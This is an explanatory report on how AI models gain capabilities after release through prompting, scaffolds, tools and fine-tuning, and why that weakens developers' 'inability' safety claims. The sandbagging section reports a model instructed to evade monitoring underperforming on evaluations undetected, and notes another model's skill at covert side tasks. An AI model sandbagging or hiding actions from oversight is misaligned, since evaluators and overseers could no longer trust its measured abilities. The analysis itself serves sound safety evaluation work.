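# How AI models gain dangerous capabilities after release, and what that does to claims of inability

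## What an inability claim says and how it can stop being true

An inability claim is the claim that an AI model cannot perform a given dangerous task well enough to matter, even with its safeguards removed. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, use such claims to justify releases. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon or break into a power station, it matters much less who uses it and what they ask it to do. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that anyone who cites capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making this argument, usually without stating it.

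When written out in full, the argument forms part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommended that AI developers adopt them too. In the paper's account, a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. The developer, they say, must state the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can reach the model, by what means and over what period. The period matters because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

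### An example from hacking

Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help a technical novice find and exploit a flaw in the software behind a country's power supply. Nobody can test this on a real grid, so the developer gives the model capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and retrieve hidden text. Security experts pick exercises that a competent attacker could solve and a novice could not. The model fails nearly all of them. The developer reasons that a real attack is at least as hard as the exercises, so the model would not enable a novice to carry one out.

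The exercises may represent real attacks poorly, or the experts may have chosen the wrong threshold. A less obvious problem is that the developer concluded that the model cannot solve the exercises, although it saw only that the model did not solve them when particular people ran it in a particular way for a few weeks.

Testing before release can last only a few weeks. The biosecurity group SecureBio was one of the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, shared preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later. Pre-release evaluation by the developer and the outsiders it invites supplies most of the evidence for an inability claim. The evaluators compare their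 findings with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability above which the claim no longer holds. In the hacking example, the threshold might be a certain share of the exercises solved.

How much a model shows in such tests depends heavily on the people running them. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to show the most it can do on a task elicitation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document on tests and safeguards published with their release, gives an example. Anthropic asked some of its in-house science fellows to try to design an agent capable of mass harm with the model's help. The fellows found that they had to draw on their own subject knowledge to phrase questions that brought out useful information, so someone who phrased the questions badly would have underestimated the model.

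Phrasing is the easiest of many enhancements, which are anything added to a trained model that raises its performance. A user who wants the model to solve the hacking exercises can also build a scaffold, a program around the model that lets it act in steps, run commands and keep notes. The model can then use the error messages from a failed attempt in its next one. The user can also raise the inference budget, the amount of computation the model may use on a task. Developers usually measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. Or the user can fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as write-ups of solved exercises. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers set during its original training. It still counts as an enhancement here because people other than the developer can do it after the developer has assessed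 and released the model.

The way outsiders access a model determines which enhancements they can use. Many models run only on machines that their developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can filter requests, cap the inference budget, refuse to offer fine-tuning and, if necessary, withdraw the model. Anyone can download, alter and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot impose these limits on the copies or recall them.

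### The problem in notation

Let C(m, e) be the performance of model m on the dangerous task when someone applies enhancement e, where e may be a whole bundle: this prompt, that scaffold, so many tokens. Let T be the capability threshold. Before release, evaluators try a set of enhancements, E₀. At some later date the set available to others is E₁, which includes E₀ and more besides. The inability claim is true at that date only if

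max C(m, e) over all e in E₁ < T.

What the evaluators measured is the maximum over E₀. The post-release gain, G, is the difference between the two:

G = max C(m, e) over E₁ − max C(m, e) over E₀.

So the claim stays true as long as G is smaller than the gap between the evaluators' best result and the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 40% of the exercises and the evaluators' best attempt solves 22%, a gap of 18 points. If a user later writes a scaffold that lets the same model solve 43%, the gain is 21 points and the claim is false, even though the developer has changed nothing.

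Because the expression contains a maximum, one successful enhancement refutes the claim, but no number of failed ones proves it. Only one person has to find that enhancement, and if they publish it, everyone else has it too. E₁ also tends to grow, because techniques seldom disappear once people know them, and a token budget that no criminal group could afford one year may be cheap the next. A developer can shrink E₁, for example by closing off fine-tuning or lowering a budget, only if it runs the model as a service and has not released the weights.

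Part of G may already exist at release, since evaluators with two or three weeks will not have tried every scaffold and training method known at the time. More testing would reduce that part. The rest comes from methods not yet invented, so a developer can only forecast it and leave a margin. Buhl and colleagues include such a margin in their illustrative safety case and require a new case once later gains have used up the margin.

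Real assessments combine many tests with expert judgement, and often have no single C and no numerical T. The AI Security Institute accepts that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, partly because evaluators become less sure that the tests represent the real danger and partly because the threshold may be in the wrong place. If the threshold is 40%, an inability claim about a model that scores 2% can survive a large error in the tests or the threshold, but a modest error would be enough to invalidate the claim if the model scores 35%.

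### New versions, sandbagging and jailbreaks

Reports that a model has "become more dangerous" often concern something other than a post-release gain, most commonly a new model under an old name. In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of its coding tool, Codex, stayed on the July version under the same name. OpenAI distinguished the two by month and assessed the August release separately. In the notation, the update replaced m with a different model, so any improvement that came from it is not evidence of what the July model can do. The same update added a slider that lets subscribers choose how much effort ChatGPT spends on a response, and moving it changes e. A ChatGPT user who noticed better answers that August could not have told which change was responsible, so anyone who wants to measure a post-release gain has to hold the model fixed.

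A new model's capabilities also don't refute an inability claim about its predecessor. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it judged that the models fell short of Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its risk framework. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level by September. The claim about GPT-5.6 may still be true, because refuting it would require getting Critical-level performance from GPT-5.6 itself.

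Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms in tests. Like weak elicitation, it makes the maximum capability that evaluators measure too low, so somebody may get more from the model later. A better scaffold or a larger budget will help with a model that is merely hard to use, but may do nothing for one that holds back. Campus Technology describes tests in which researchers instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, and the model could then underperform on evaluations without detection. This is evidence that the model can sandbag when instructed, but little evidence about whether it would do so unprompted. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no instances of sandbagging. That finding is less reassuring because, in the same document, Anthropic ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected.

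Finally, a jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards, meaning its training to refuse harmful requests and the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Jailbreaks matter a great deal to safety, but they don't change whether an inability claim is true, because the claim is about what the model could do without safeguards. Someone who tricks a model into answering a forbidden question gains access to an ability the model already had, so C(m, e) doesn't change. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as "the same underlying model". Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Because the underlying model is the same, an inability claim about either product applies to both.

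For the same reason, evaluators who want to test ability seek a model without safeguards. SecureBio received a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards. Anthropic ran much of its biology testing on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot of Mythos 5.1, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Even that snapshot sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic believes that this did not significantly affect its conclusions, and it may well be right, but a leftover safeguard still lowered scores that were meant to measure ability without safeguards.

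### The inability claims of late 2026

Frontier developers have given up many inability claims. Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two levels. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-1, and treats the model as though it does. The test results support this decision. On a set of virology problems that include images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts average 0.221.

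OpenAI has gone further in cybersecurity. It rates both of its November models Critical for cybersecurity and High, the level below, for biology and chemistry, according to a passage from its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). For abilities like these, the developer's case has to rest on safeguards. Anthropic was as plain about cybersecurity in June, writing in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5 to cause serious damage.

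The remaining inability claims mostly concern the next level up. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged in September, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this threshold. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. No expert in the tests rated the model's help at the level of a world-leading specialist.

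Those are weaknesses of the model as the testers used it, generally with extended reasoning, web search and research tools. One of Anthropic's exercises suggests how much the setup around the model can matter. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The plant pathologists did slightly better on average than the general microbiologists, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best microbiologist team beat one of the pathologist teams on every measure. The task was defensive and the sample tiny, but the microbiologists made up much of the gap in expertise when working with a skilled operator, which is close to what the CB-2 threshold is about.

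Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the verdict but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it. Without that, an outsider cannot tell how much capability the model could gain after release before the claim stopped being true. Mowshowitz also expects that someone will eventually find a way around these models' characteristic failures, and he doubts that current tests would give warning of it.

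The remaining claim of inability looks weaker for automated AI research. In September, Anthropic said that it had not observed AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress, and that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers. In November, it again said that its new model was below the threshold. Mowshowitz rejects the November decision, citing an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. OpenAI has conceded that GPT-6.2 Astra reaches its High level for AI self-improvement, but maintains that the companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not. In biology, OpenAI also tests for its Critical level and places both models below it. Mowshowitz also doubts that they reach that level, but is not confident of this.

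Anthropic also makes a claim about what its models could do on their own initiative. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its argument about misaligned AI with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to take actions while hiding them from oversight. Anthropic lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

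Inability claims about weaker models also remain in use, sometimes as part of the safeguards on stronger models. When a user of Fable 5 sent a high-risk request, Anthropic's system passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), that model lacked the reasoning ability to complete such requests. The safeguard on Fable 5 depends partly on this inability, so a user who found a way to draw more capability from Opus 4.8 would weaken it. According to the AI Security Institute, a developer whose safety case rests on safeguards against misuse still has to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

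Developers of open-weight models depend on inability claims more than anyone. A company that serves its model from its own machines can treat the model as having reached a dangerous capability threshold and add filters, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with a copy can run it without the filters and train away its refusals, so the developer has little else to rely on if the inability claim turns out to be false.

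## Abilities that users found in released models

Users have often got better results from a language model than its first testers did. The best-documented cases come from school mathematics, chess, medical exams and hacking exercises. None of these made a model dangerous, but they show how far a score can rise without any change to the model. Each case needs checking, because some well-known examples compare two different models, and others start from a prompt so poor that almost any change would have helped.

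### How a prompt can raise performance

A language model writes one token at a time and computes each token from all the text before it. A prompt changes that text but not the model's parameters. When OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020, it showed that the model could do a new task without further training if the prompt included a few solved examples. OpenAI published this method along with the model, so evaluators could use it from the start.

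Solved examples that gave only the answer helped little with problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) also wrote out the reasoning in each example. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After answer-only examples, the model answered 27. After examples with reasoning, it wrote that 23 minus 20 leaves 3, and that 3 plus 6 makes 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the largest version of Google's PaLM model scored 17.9% with answer-only examples and 56.9% with reasoning included.

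The usual explanation is that a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer at once, the whole calculation must fit within that amount, but if it writes down an intermediate result first, it can use that result when computing later tokens.

Wei and colleagues tested this explanation with variations on their prompt. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra tokens to compute over but no useful text to build on. It did about as well as it did with ordinary examples. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either, so the gain did not come only from the examples prompting the model to recall relevant knowledge. Having the model write only an equation before the answer helped with problems of one or two steps, but not much with GSM8K. The gain therefore seems to depend on the model writing useful intermediate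 text before it answers.

The method also helped only models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than they did without it. An evaluator who tried the method on a small model and discarded it would have underestimated what a larger model could do.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues got a similar effect without any examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then asked for the final answer in a second prompt. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3, rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

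"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a model's score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7% without any change to the model. However, 17.7% was not the best score available without the phrase. Eight ordinary solved examples gave 33.8%, so the improvement over the best ordinary prompt was 45 points, not 61. Eight examples with reasoning gave 93.0%, so the phrase did not raise the maximum score, but it let people who had no worked examples get most of the way there.

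The same experiments also show how much a poor baseline can exaggerate a gain. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, the phrase raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% when the researchers used one pair of prompts to extract the answers. With a different extraction prompt, the phrase lowered the score from 54.3% to 52.3%.

The ability to reason went unnoticed in text-davinci-002 for a matter of months at most. OpenAI released this version of GPT-3 in early 2022, after further training with data that ran to June 2021. Wei and colleagues first circulated their paper in January 2022, and Kojima and colleagues ran most of their tests that April and May. These dates don't support the conclusion that GPT-3 had been able to reason since 2020 and that nobody noticed for two years.

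The idea was also not entirely new. According to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), other researchers had already made models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads". OpenAI's evaluators could have tried something similar before releasing text-davinci-002. Google's own researchers found PaLM's gain before the public could use the model, so it was not a post-release gain.

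### Chess and medical exams

In 2023 ChatGPT was known for making illegal chess moves. The forum post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that people were prompting it badly, and that with a suitable prompt it played at an Elo chess rating of around 1000, roughly that of a casual player. That September OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and within days users found that it played much better. A later correction to the post puts the new model at 1800 to 2000 Elo, the level of a strong club player, with consistently legal moves.

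Users got this result by giving the model the moves so far in standard chess notation and letting it continue the game. The training data is a likely reason this works. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-4's training data included games in this notation, all by players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI's statement covers only GPT-4, but if gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on similar data, continuing a game record accurately would mean playing at about that level.

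Better prompts took ChatGPT from making illegal chess moves to playing at about 1000 Elo, which is a gain from elicitation. The further rise to 1800 came with a different model, which OpenAI had trained to continue text rather than to chat, so users did not draw those 800 points out of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's failures also did not show that every model in the GPT-3.5 family was unable to play. It is unclear whether OpenAI measured the new model's chess before release, but some of its staff may well have expected the result, since OpenAI selects its training data.

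Prompts still affected performance after that. Willison describes experiments in which showing the model three examples of valid play greatly improved its results. It also helped to have the model repeat every earlier move before choosing the next one, probably for the same reason that chain of thought helps in arithmetic, since repeating the moves puts the state of the game into text the model has just written.

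OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That November, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) that prompting alone had raised GPT-4's accuracy above 90% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. With this prompting, GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors than the best models with specialist medical training. Their method, Medprompt, finds solved questions similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt, along with reasoning written by GPT-4. The model then answers the new question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt combines the answers.

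The 27% figure compares GPT-4 with other models, so it does not measure how much GPT-4 itself gained. It implies that the best specialist model scored about 86%, roughly four points behind GPT-4. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) provides better evidence of a gain, as it reports that each of the three techniques significantly improved the score. OpenAI had also revised GPT-4 in June 2023, so comparisons with results from that spring may combine the effects of a new version and new prompts.

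An earlier study had already tested GPT-4's medical knowledge, so Medprompt raised the score on a known ability. This matters for inability claims because Medprompt's designers, unlike Anthropic's science fellows, needed no subject expertise to raise scores on exam questions, only a general prompting method.

### The InterCode hacking benchmark

*InterCode* (2023) introduced a set of 100 capture-the-flag exercises from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. In each exercise, the model types commands and reads their output to find a piece of hidden text, called the flag. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in 2023. *Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) concluded that language agents had rudimentary knowledge of cybersecurity but could not perform multi-step tasks "out-of-the-box".

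*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists successive AI scores on capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 challenges. In September, Abramovich and colleagues solved 72 of 100 with EnIGMA, an agent that could operate interactive tools. In December, Turtayev and colleagues solved 81 of 85, or 95%, with a simpler agent.

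These teams used different models and somewhat different exercises. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 of the 100 exercises, mostly because those exercises relied on internet resources that no longer existed. If all 40 that GPT-4 originally solved were among the remaining 85, this change alone would have raised its score from 40% to 47%. When Turtayev and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the 85 with an agent like the original, it again solved 40.

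Their experiments also separate the effect of newer models from that of better elicitation. With the old agent and one attempt per exercise, GPT-4 solved 40 exercises, the newer GPT-4o solved only 26, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 49. With the new agent and up to five attempts, GPT-4o solved 79. Letting o1-preview write the plan raised the total to 81.

The record is 41 exercises above the old GPT-4 result. Switching from GPT-4 to GPT-4o reduced the number solved by 14, better elicitation of GPT-4o added 53, and using o1-preview for planning added 2. These contributions would differ if the changes were made in another order, and Turtayev and colleagues report no result for the original GPT-4 with the new agent. Still, better elicitation of a single model clearly contributed more than newer models did. Some of the gain from elicitation came from retrying, since ten attempts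 with the old agent raised GPT-4o's result from 26 to 43.

Much of the remaining gain came from loosening the agent's limits and giving it better tools. The old agent allowed ten actions, remembered the last five and showed the model only 500 characters of each output. Models often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. The new agent had up to 30 turns, a full history and more hacking tools. It also had the model write down a thought before each action, a form of chain of thought known as ReAct. When the researchers removed these improvements one at a time, the score fell by three to eight exercises. The effort took weeks, about as long as outside testers get with a new model before release.

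ReAct does not reliably improve performance, though. In the original InterCode experiments, it raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score from 47.3% to 58.7% on database queries but lowered it from 46.5% to 20.5% on command-line tasks. The comparison slightly favors the other method, which stopped as soon as the answer was correct, while under ReAct the model had to judge when it was finished. Even so, an evaluator who tried ReAct only on the command-line tasks would have had good reason to drop it.

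Memorised answers may have raised some of the scores. The researchers noticed their agent guessing flags that belonged to other exercises. When they told it to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns, although those seven may have been easy. They suspect that OpenAI's training data included part of the benchmark. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) later studied six models and found that the median share of InterCode flags that came from genuine solutions rather than shortcuts was 64%. Memorisation and shortcuts make 95% a poor measure of hacking skill. They weaken the comparison between GPT-4o's two scores less, because the model had the same training data both times, though a better agent may also have helped it find more shortcuts.

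Turtayev and colleagues say their result contradicts earlier research, including OpenAI's published assessment of GPT-4o, which suggested that leading models could not do cybersecurity. Of all the cases up to 2024, this comes closest to overturning an inability claim. It shows that tests with a weak agent can miss most of what a model can do on high-school exercises. Showing that GPT-4o could cause serious harm would require much harder tests. Weak elicitation may also partly explain Gemini 1.0's low score in DeepMind's tests, but Turtayev and colleagues tested only OpenAI's models.

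| Model | Discovery | Change | Before and after | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, not yet public | 2022 | Reasoning in the solved examples | GSM8K: 17.9% to 56.9% | Yes, but before release |
| text-davinci-002, early 2022 | April–May 2022 | "Let's think step by step" | MultiArith: 33.8% with ordinary examples, 78.7% with the phrase | Yes |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, September 2023 | September 2023 | Game record to continue | About 1000 Elo for ChatGPT, 1800–2000 for the new model | No |
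| GPT-4, March 2023 | November 2023 | Medprompt | MedQA: about 86% for the best specialist model, over 90% for GPT-4 | No |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | December 2024 | Better agent and more attempts | InterCode: 26 of 85 to 79 of 85 | Yes |

### The ciphers of autumn 2026

Users are still finding abilities in released models. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. In October 2026 he said that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). One solver, the engineer Carter Church, decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals after learning "very little" about code-breaking. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that Church gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image,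 and that the model finished six hours later.

The timing suggests that new models were the main cause. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Two weeks later, the blogger prinz published the model's decryption of a message from November 1918 (*GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, 2026). The message used a key that the Germans were thought to have adopted only that December, which may be why earlier code-breakers missed it. The historian Breen also thinks that current models can help solve open historical problems in a way that models from a year earlier could not (*AI labs need to start funding historical research*, 2026).

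*Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) comes closer to a comparison between models. Jaff had spent months trying to get various leading models to solve an important cipher, without a verified success. In August, Claude Fable 5.1 solved one from 1653 in 44 minutes. The prompt was simple, though it included encouragement and a suggestion that the model look up its own achievements in mathematics. The cipher is two lines of 32 numbers, printed after 32 numbered paragraphs. Each number gives the position of a word in the corresponding paragraph, and the first letters of those words spell a royalist prayer.

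Jaff thinks other models might also solve this cipher, because the clue is so simple, and credits Fable 5.1 mainly with noticing that the problem was tractable. The earlier attempts may have been on harder ciphers. Successes also attract more people to the list, and failed attempts rarely make the news. Older models had some ability too. Earlier in the year, *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* examined how GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o handled encrypted postcards, most of them in simple ciphers.

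None of these solutions shows that a developer's safety assessment was wrong. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, notes that GPT-6 Astra has had a Critical rating for cybersecurity since its launch, so solving the ciphers did not contradict any claim of inability in that field. Researchers had also been measuring code-breaking. In July, Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, drew attention to a benchmark of 191 tasks on which five leading models broke between 65% and 86% of the modern schemes with known practical weaknesses. The benchmark does not cover Napoleonic handwriting, but an untested use refutes an assessment only if it requires an ability that the assessment ruled out.

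Changes in wording alone are now less likely to produce gains as large as those from "Let's think step by step", probably because developers train their models to reason before answering and evaluators test them that way. The ciphers could still reveal a post-release gain in older models. One test would be to give GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the same images, prompts and six hours that Church gave GPT-6 Astra. If it solved many of the ciphers, part of the new models' apparent ability was already available in July.

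## Scaffolds, tools and retrieval

Much of GPT-4o's improvement on the hacking exercises came from a better scaffold, which many programmers call a harness. Anyone who can send requests to a model can write a new scaffold for it after release, without access to the weights. Experiments since 2024 have found gains from zero to almost 50 percentage points, so the average is less useful than knowing when a scaffold helps.

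### One cycle of the agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a web server will not start. The scaffold first sends the model a prompt that describes the task, lists the tools and explains how to request one. The model replies with text that includes a command to print the end of the server's log. The scaffold picks out the command, runs it, adds the output to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back. The log shows that another program is using the same network port, so the model requests a list of running programs. The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens.

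Only the text that the scaffold sends carries over from one model call to the next. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and concludes that real scaffolds combine a few loop components rather than falling into distinct types. A designer can therefore improve one part, such as memory, without changing the rest.

Memory matters because a model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and the transcript of a long task can exceed that limit. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran coding models in three scaffolds on 45 hard bug-fixing tasks. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, keeps the full transcript, and 11 of one model's 45 attempts in it ended when the transcript grew too long. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, condense older material and lost at most one attempt this way. But the model also failed most of those 11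 tasks in the other two scaffolds, so better memory would have led to few additional successes. Memory can matter more for models that can read less at once. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which better transcript management nearly doubled a small model's score when it could read only 20,000 tokens.

A scaffold also determines what happens after something goes wrong. When a response from the model Qwen3.8-27B hit the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, while OpenCode did not. On a set of 445 tasks, 34 OpenCode attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. OpenCode's success rate was 8 to 9 points below that of the other two scaffolds. Raising the maximum length on the affected tasks increased OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This suggests that the cut-offs contributed to its lower success rate, although an increase of that size could also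 be due to chance.

Even one instruction can help an agent recover. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) encouraged an agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A short script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal but no advice about the task. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover, rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points across four configurations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent also used more tokens, which may account for some of the gain.

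Some scaffolds make the model write a plan before it uses any tools. This can keep a long task on course, but the model may also stick to a bad plan. METR observed Claude Opus 4.5 follow a four-step plan in Claude Code, find at the last step that its solution was poor, and submit it anyway. Scripting a routine decision can work better than leaving it to the model. Rodionov's agent already had instructions on when to restart a game, but moving that decision into the script closed 34–60% of the gap between the general agent and one designed for these games.

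A scaffold can compare several possible actions before it runs one. METR's Triframe scaffold calls the model once to suggest a strategy, several times to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals. It then runs only the highest-rated action. This should help when a model is better at recognising a good action than at producing one, but every step uses more tokens.

### What tools and retrieval add

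A language model that multiplies two long numbers has to predict the digits of the answer, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. If the model instead writes a short program and the scaffold runs it, the arithmetic will be exact. The model still has to translate the problem into code correctly, but the computer does the arithmetic, which the model does badly. Code execution also lets a model check its work, for example by running a program's tests after editing the code.

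Once a model has one general-purpose tool, more tools may add little. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and, in a separate test, the command line. Both times, Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hard tasks changed by at most one task, presumably because it could do the same work with the remaining tools. An evaluator who gives a strong model a command line has probably captured most of the gain from tools on coding tasks. Tasks that require specialised scientific software could be different.

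Retrieval supplies facts that the model never learned. Training data ends at some date, and models often recall rare facts poorly. With a search tool, the model writes a query, and the scaffold fetches web pages or passages from a private collection and adds them to the transcript. The model can use those facts while they remain in the transcript.

Web access can change results greatly when somebody has already published the answer. Liu and Han initially gave their agents access to the web, and in 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix for the bug. They discarded those runs because copying a fix is poor evidence that a model can write one. Copying might still count as evidence against a claim of inability. If the dangerous task is to produce a working attack on some software, a model that finds and adapts a published attack has performed it. But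 if a novice could have found the same attack with a search engine, the model has added little to the danger.

A model with web search can become more capable after release even if nobody improves its scaffold, because new documents keep appearing online. A test with web search covers only the documents available at the time, but a user a year later can give the same model anything published since.

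### METR's experiment of March 2024

In March 2024, METR tried to estimate how much margin evaluators should leave for later improvements. It ran a series of agents on 195 tasks from 12 families, including repairing servers, building simple websites and answering difficult science questions with web access. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its results had levelled off.

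METR began the series by testing the raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, in a basic scaffold with a command line and Python. It then tested the March and June 2023 versions, which OpenAI had trained further, in the same scaffold. The success rate rose from 5% for the raw model to 30% for the June version. In METR's most advanced scaffold, switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 brought a comparable improvement.

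Next, METR kept the June version and improved the scaffold in stages. It adopted OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and vision. In the last stage, GPT-4 generated eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the rise was not statistically significant. Both figures had error bars of 6 points on either side, so the true gain could have been zero, or perhaps twice as large.

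METR concluded that evaluators should give a model basic training as an agent before testing it. It also saw the result as tentative evidence that a model with such training is hard to improve dramatically. The earlier 25 points came from OpenAI changing the parameters, so only the last 8 measure what METR added to a finished model. Versions of two open-source agents, AutoGPT and LangChain's ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

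METR gave several reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents, and kept some task families only after an agent using GPT-4 Turbo solved at least one task. That would exaggerate the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% was probably too low.

The estimates might also be too low. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 for tasks like these, and METR thought dangerous tasks might be further from that training and leave more room for easy improvements. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and it left many obvious techniques untried, such as training the model on human demonstrations. These objections apply mainly to the 8 points from METR's own work, whereas the poor prompts for the raw model affect only the 25 points from OpenAI's work. METR expected "substantial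 headroom to remain".

### Newer comparisons

METR returned to the question in February 2026, because readers suspected that its simple scaffolds were holding models back. It compared them with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI tune for their own models. METR measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent can complete with a 50% success rate. To estimate the uncertainty, it recalculated the results on many random resamples of its tasks. Claude Code beat a plain ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples with Opus 4.5, while Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

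One possible reason is that companies design these products to work with a person. In many runs, GPT-5 in Codex ended by offering further help, although no user was present. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5 rather than the version specialised for Codex. It doubted that the specialised version would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller gain could matter for a model close to a capability threshold.

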